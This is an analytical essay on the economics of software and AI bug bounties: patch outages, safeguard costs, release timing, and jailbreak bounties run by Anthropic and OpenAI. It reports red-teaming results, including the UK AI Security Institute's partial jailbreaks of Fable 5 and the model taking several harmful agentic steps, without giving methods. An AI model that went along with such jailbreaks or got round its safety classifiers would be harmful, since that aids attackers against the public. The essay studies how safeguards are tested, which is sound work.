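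Organisations that install many fixes in a hurry sometimes break their own systems. Emergency patches often go into core systems within hours without full testing, according to Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installed 60 separate patches in a month would have about a 6% chance of at least one outage. With 1,200 patches, the chance would be about 70%. Companies bundle many fixes into each update, so the real increase is smaller, but a bundle that fails is also harder to diagnose.

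In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe a run of failures that month for the Associated Press. The failures affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the network of the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

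Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to flaws found with AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to restart after patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. The NSA had described the work only as routine maintenance.

The other cases are weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Experts told The Straits Times that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the recent disruptions, although the causes were still unclear when they spoke.

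Much of this burden falls on people who never chose the software. A bank's engineers spend a weekend installing an urgent patch, and if it fails, customers can't make payments. The finder is paid and the software's maker gets a fixed product, but neither experiences most of the disruption.

Most flaws probably don't justify such haste. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Patching only those would avoid nearly all the work, but an organisation can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and some of the others were safe only because people patched them quickly. It can still start with the flaws that attackers are already using and test the remaining patches properly. A company that runs a bounty can help by saying clearly which of its fixes are urgent.

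### Whether the costs reach prices

No study measures whether AI companies pass the cost of bounties and safeguards on to customers. Economic theory gives some reason to expect the two kinds of cost to affect prices differently.

Bounty rewards don't rise with each request a customer makes, so they give a company little reason to change its price. They are also small. Anthropic's first private bounty for its classifiers cost $95,000, or about a tenth of a cent per person if spread over 100 million users. The staff who build safeguards cost more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. Staff costs don't rise with each request either, although the company would have to earn the money back eventually.

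Classifiers use computing on every request, so they are more likely to affect prices. In a textbook model, a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any increase in the cost of serving a customer. Perfectly competitive companies with identical, constant costs pass on all of it. If a request costs 2 cents to serve, the first generation of classifiers would add about 0.47 cents and the next about 0.02 cents. A company passing on half would raise its price per request by about 0.24 cents for the first generation and 0.01 cents for the next. Competition from developers without such classifiers could make the increase smaller.

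Safeguards can also lower prices. In Choi and colleagues' model, users will pay less for software if they expect to lose time on updates or money to attacks. Customers who expect refusals should likewise be willing to pay less for an AI model, so the developer bears part of the cost of its false positives. But if everyone pays the same price, the developer's revenue depends mostly on how refusals affect customers who are close to leaving. A biologist who depends on the model for other work may keep paying full price even though refusals harm her far more than the average user.

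A company can also pass on a cost without changing the price. If it sends 2% of a customer's requests to a model that is half as useful to him, he gets 1% less value for the same subscription. Lower usage limits have a similar effect. A study of published prices alone would miss both.

Anthropic's move from its first classifiers to the next generation would be a useful case to study. By its figures, the computing needed to serve a guarded request fell about 18%, from 123.7% of the unguarded amount to 101%. A researcher could check whether prices fell or usage limits rose soon afterwards, compared with models whose safeguards hadn't changed. The result would still be uncertain, because developers often release new models and find cheaper ways to run old ones around the time they change safeguards.

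## Whether paid discovery makes releases safer

A bounty can change how carefully a company tests a product before releasing it. Having to pay for every flaw that outsiders report gives the company a reason to remove flaws first, but if outsiders will find them cheaply after release, the company also has a reason to test less and release sooner.

Whether a bounty makes releases safer depends on what a released flaw cost the company before the bounty. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that costs the company $100,000, so releasing it costs $10,000 on average. The company then opens a bounty, and outsiders report 30% of the flaws before anyone attacks. Each report costs $7,000 in rewards and staff time, so the average cost of a released flaw falls to $9,100 (30% of $7,000 plus 70% of $10,000). Testing that costs $9,500 for each flaw it removes saved the company money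 before the bounty, but now it costs more than releasing the flaws.

If strangers suffer nine-tenths of the damage, the same attack costs the company only $10,000. A released flaw then costs it $1,000 without a bounty and $2,800 with one, so the bounty nearly triples its incentive to prevent flaws. But the company loses $1,800 on the bounty for every flaw it releases, so it would run one only for some other reason, such as pleasing customers or governments. Anthropic noted in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) that its new bounty fitted voluntary commitments it had made to the White House and through the G7.

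A company therefore tends to test less when a bounty saves it money, as Zhou and Hui also expect, and more when the bounty costs it money.

### How much less testing cancels the benefit

Suppose a company used to ship 100 flaws, and a bounty now finds and fixes 30% of whatever it ships. If it tests as carefully as before, 70 flaws remain. If it tests less and ships 130, 91 remain, and users are still better off. Once it ships more than about 143, more than 100 remain and users are worse off than they were without the bounty. In general,

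break-even number of flaws = old number ÷ (1 − share the bounty fixes)

A bounty that fixes 10% of flaws has a break-even of 111, and one that fixes 50% has a break-even of 200.

The break-even of 143 is based on every fix being immediate. If users are exposed to the average reported flaw for a quarter of the product's life before it is fixed, the bounty removes only 22.5% of their exposure, and the break-even falls to 129.

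Which flaws the company stops catching also matters. If they are easy ones, and outsiders would find 80% of them, the company could ship 250 flaws before users were worse off. If outsiders would find only 10%, the limit is 133. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) cites Votipka and colleagues' survey of 25 people, which found important differences in how bounty hunters and companies' own testers look for flaws. Because of such differences, outsiders are valuable when they work alongside the company's own testers but are poor replacements for them.

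### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can release a product early with more bugs and patch it later. The model doesn't include bounties, but it explains why the ability to patch affects the release date. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people install it. A $500,000 patch costs $50 per user with 10,000 users, but five cents per user with 10 million. A carmaker that had to replace a $50 part in 10 million cars would pay $500 million. A software company with a large market therefore has more reason to release early and patch later.

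In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2003 working paper, Arora and colleagues model a monopolist that releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Presumably it can't charge for all the value people would get from having the product sooner. The paper also models two competing companies. The one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but gives customers better support.

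These results apply better to a bug that crashes the user's own computer than to a jailbreak that helps someone harm strangers. Strangers gain little from an early release, so the best release date is later if they bear much of the risk. The argument about costs applies to AI more directly, because retraining a classifier protects every user of a hosted model at once. That gives AI companies a reason to release early and fix later, even without a bounty. But *Patching the Cloud* suggests a reason to wait, because it treats a company that runs the software itself as bearing more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it.

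According to Gal-Or and colleagues, Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob showed in 2012 that a company that keeps testing after release may release a product early, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime.

Gal-Or and colleagues model how a bounty affects a company's choice of release date. In their model, each further week of testing removes less risk than the last and costs more in lost sales. The company releases the product when another week would cost more than it saved. They prove that in their main model, a company that benefits from offering a bounty always releases earlier than it would without one.

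For example, suppose the chance that a severe flaw remains is 20% after four weeks of testing, 16% after five, 13% after six and 11% after seven. The fifth week of delay costs $20,000, the sixth $22,000 and the seventh $24,000. If a remaining flaw costs the company $1 million on average, the sixth week saves $30,000 but the seventh would save only $20,000, so the company releases after six weeks. If a bounty cuts the average cost of a flaw to $600,000, the sixth week would save only $18,000, so the company releases after five.

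Whether users are safer depends on why the company's cost fell. The table compares two bounties that both cut it to $600,000.

| | No bounty | Bounty that beats attackers to flaws | Bounty that mostly keeps reports quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of testing | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a severe flaw remains | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Chance that attackers find it first | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 6.5% | 4% | 7.2% |

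The bounty that beats attackers saves the company money by reducing attacks, and users are safer despite the earlier release. The quiet bounty saves money mainly because researchers who used to publish flaws now agree to keep them confidential. This spares the company $400,000 of bad publicity per flaw but does little to stop attackers. In practice, secrecy can also protect users, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Users are worse off only if the bounty cuts the company's costs by much more than it cuts the danger.

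Gal-Or and colleagues wrote in a 2025 abstract that bounties push companies towards "accelerated—albeit riskier—software launches". They were more cautious in their 2026 paper, where they limited the claim to the main model and warned that the effect could disappear if fixes are slow, if the company receives too many poor reports, or if it gains little by launching early.

Their model also gives customers a reason not to take a large reward as a sign of careful testing. The best reward for severe flaws is higher when such flaws are more likely to remain at release, so a company that raises its reward may simply expect more of them.

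### What the data on companies can show

Zhou, Hui and Kwon, in *Incentivizing Crowds and Inter-Group Spillovers*, found that core members of the Python programming language project contributed less after the Internet Bug Bounty began paying outsiders to report flaws in the language. They compared the change in these members' contributions with the change among Java developers to allow for trends that affected both languages.

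An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions*, found that core members reported fewer bugs and also suggested fewer improvements, which the bounty didn't pay for. The likely reasons were competition from outsiders and fewer chances to learn, since someone who hunts for bugs also notices what else needs work. Neither loss of interest nor having too many reports to handle explained the drop.

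This is good evidence that paid outsiders can displace insiders, but a company, unlike an open-source project, can order its employees to keep testing. The study also doesn't show that Python became less secure, because outsiders may have found more flaws than the core members stopped finding. For an AI company, the loss of learning could be the more serious problem, since staff who leave attacks to outsiders may become worse at designing the next classifier.

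Some companies might do better to hire the outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* describes MIT research on 61 HackerOne programmes and one run by Facebook, in which a small elite submitted most of the reports and the best ones. A company that employs such people can have them test a product before release.

Data on breaches are harder to interpret. *Does the Outsider Help?* finds that companies suffer more data breaches after adopting a bounty, except for highly risk-averse companies, which suffer fewer. A bounty might attract malicious hackers as well as honest ones, but a company may also adopt a bounty because it is already at risk of a breach.

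Suppose 20 of 100 companies each have a 30% chance of a breach every year, and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. The 20 risky companies offer bounties, which cut their chance to 20%. They still have breaches at four times the rate of the others, even though the bounties prevent a third of their breaches.

Other factors can make bounties look better than they are. A company that opens one after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, with or without the bounty. Companies with large security budgets may also be more likely to run bounties and less likely to suffer breaches. A better study would compare companies that opened bounties with similar ones that opened them a year or two later, and record how many hours each spent on testing before release. No such figures seem to exist for AI companies.

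### AI bounties before and after release

If testers find a jailbreak before release, the developer can improve its classifier, narrow the product or delay the launch before any attacker has a chance to use the flaw. This matters most for open-weight models, whose makers can't recall them. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Decker, 2021) summarises advice from Suresh Malladi and Hemang Subramanian to invite selected researchers before or during a trial release and open the bounty more widely later. An open bounty before release could expose flaws that ruin the launch.

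Anthropic has run several bounties before release, while OpenAI's biology bounty appears to cover models already in use, since applicants need a ChatGPT account. Neither company promises in its bounty announcements to delay a release if testers succeed.

| Bounty | Timing | Could a finding have stopped a release? | Did one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Before deployment of a new safeguard system | It could have sent the design back, but no model launch depended on it | No |
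| Anthropic, May 2025 | Ended four days before the launch of Claude Opus 4 | Probably, if it showed that the safeguards fell short of Anthropic's own standard | No reported delay |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, 2026 | Before launch | Probably, because Anthropic wanted safeguards in place first | No |
| OpenAI, biology, 2026 | Apparently after launch | No, but it could have led to new restrictions or affected a later model | No reported withdrawal |

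The May 2025 test had the clearest link to a release policy. Anthropic (2025) said it needed the classifiers, among other protections, to meet its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it expected some future models to require. A universal jailbreak would have suggested that the classifiers weren't good enough. But participants attacked them on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the bounty closed on May 18. Opus 4 launched on May 22, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on that model the same day. Four days would have left little time to fix a serious flaw found at the end of the first test without delaying the launch.

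OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme in July 2026, starting with GPT-5.6 and continuing with later models. If the company runs the same test on each new model before launch, it could hold back any model that is easier to break than its predecessor, but it hasn't promised to do so.

Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the public and said it would release models with such capabilities once it had safeguards in place. A disastrous test result could therefore have delayed the launch. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* (2026) reports that participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks.

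The UK AI Security Institute got further in less time. Within a few hours of testing the launch version, it developed a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could make the model take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, although the model never completed a long attack. The institute said these were interim results from a shortened testing period and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time it took.

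Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway and planned further tests with the institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and the company had evidently decided that partial jailbreaks were acceptable. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic hadn't published a rule for what result would have been unacceptable. Instead of delaying the release, it could also have blocked more harmless requests, as it did with almost all of biology.

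A thousand hours is also little compared with the time people spend trying to break a popular model after launch. If 200 million people can use a model and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to break it, that adds up to 20,000 hours, 20 times what the bounty's participants spent. Amazon's report on Fable 5, for example, came within days of the launch.

After the launch, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have staff monitor reports around the clock. These commitments are more specific about how the company would respond to a finding than any of its earlier bounty announcements, though they don't include withdrawing a model.

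A strict condition for release would give a company an incentive to test less thoroughly. Suppose a universal jailbreak would delay a launch by two weeks, at $10 million a week. The company might offer $25,000 for the jailbreak, but the delay would cost it $20 million. It would have reason to invite fewer testers, give them less time or define "universal" more narrowly. An outside body should therefore choose the testers and set the pass mark before testing begins. When Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, it didn't mention a right to stop a release.

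### Competition, reputation and the law

Competition makes delay more expensive. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told SC Media that being first to market with a model like Fable 5 matters. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release similarly capable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months. If that prediction was right, waiting a year would have cost Anthropic sales and protected the public only until a rival released its own model.

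Fear of bad publicity can make companies more careful, but only if outsiders learn what went wrong. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a field experiment by Tang and Whinston (2020), in which publicly listing and ranking negligent organisations made them more careful about security. Some unlisted organisations improved too. OpenAI's biology bounty can't create this pressure while participants must keep all their findings secret. OpenAI could keep the jailbreak methods secret and still publish how many it bought for each model and how long it took to fix them.

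Liability could have a much larger effect than bounties. In the example where strangers suffer nine-tenths of the damage, the bounty raises the company's cost per released flaw from $1,000 to $2,800. Making the company pay for all the damage would raise that cost to $9,100 with the bounty, or $10,000 without it. A bounty also creates a record of what the company knew, which injured people could use in court. This gives the company a reason to fix reported flaws quickly, but it may discourage some companies from asking for reports.

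State laws mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade news site The Paypers. If a week's delay costs $10 million, a $1 million fine won't deter a company determined to launch.

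Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company wrote a pass mark for bounties into its published framework, which the law doesn't require, an auditor could check whether the company had followed it. But a yearly audit might come months after the launch in question.

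The federal government has shown it can stop a release much faster, though the Fable 5 order followed no published standard for jailbreaks. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* (2026), Senator Mark Warner called for Congress to set out in law how the government should test and approve frontier models. With clear rules, companies would know before launch which findings could stop a release.

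### Discipline or reassurance

Bounties are too small to discipline AI companies through expense alone. A hundred universal jailbreaks at $50,000 each would cost $5 million, as much as half a week's delay in the earlier example. Bounties more plausibly work through what the company learns. Once a tester has shown that a safeguard fails, managers can no longer assume it works, and employees who want a delay have evidence to support them. The finder also knows about the flaw and may notice if the company releases the model without fixing it.

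Anthropic's record offers some support for this view. It kept its Mythos models from the public while it built safeguards, and it redesigned its classifiers between bounties. It also published the UK institute's unfavourable results, which a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out.

A company that runs its own bounty chooses the testers, the target, the definition of success and what to publish. It may tell customers that 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but not how skilled the testers were. Anthropic knew about the UK institute's partial jailbreak before launch and, as far as outsiders can tell, still released the model on schedule. When Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's denial and mentioned the extensive testing before launch. Test results can therefore help a company defend a release even if they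 didn't affect its timing.

A company may report a good result before launch because it waited until its safeguards were strong or because it chose an easy test. A bad result would be more informative. If a company published its pass mark in advance and then postponed a launch because its safeguards fell short in testing, that would be strong evidence of discipline. This has not yet happened with any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounties, so there is better evidence that bounties improve safeguards than that they delay unsafe releases.
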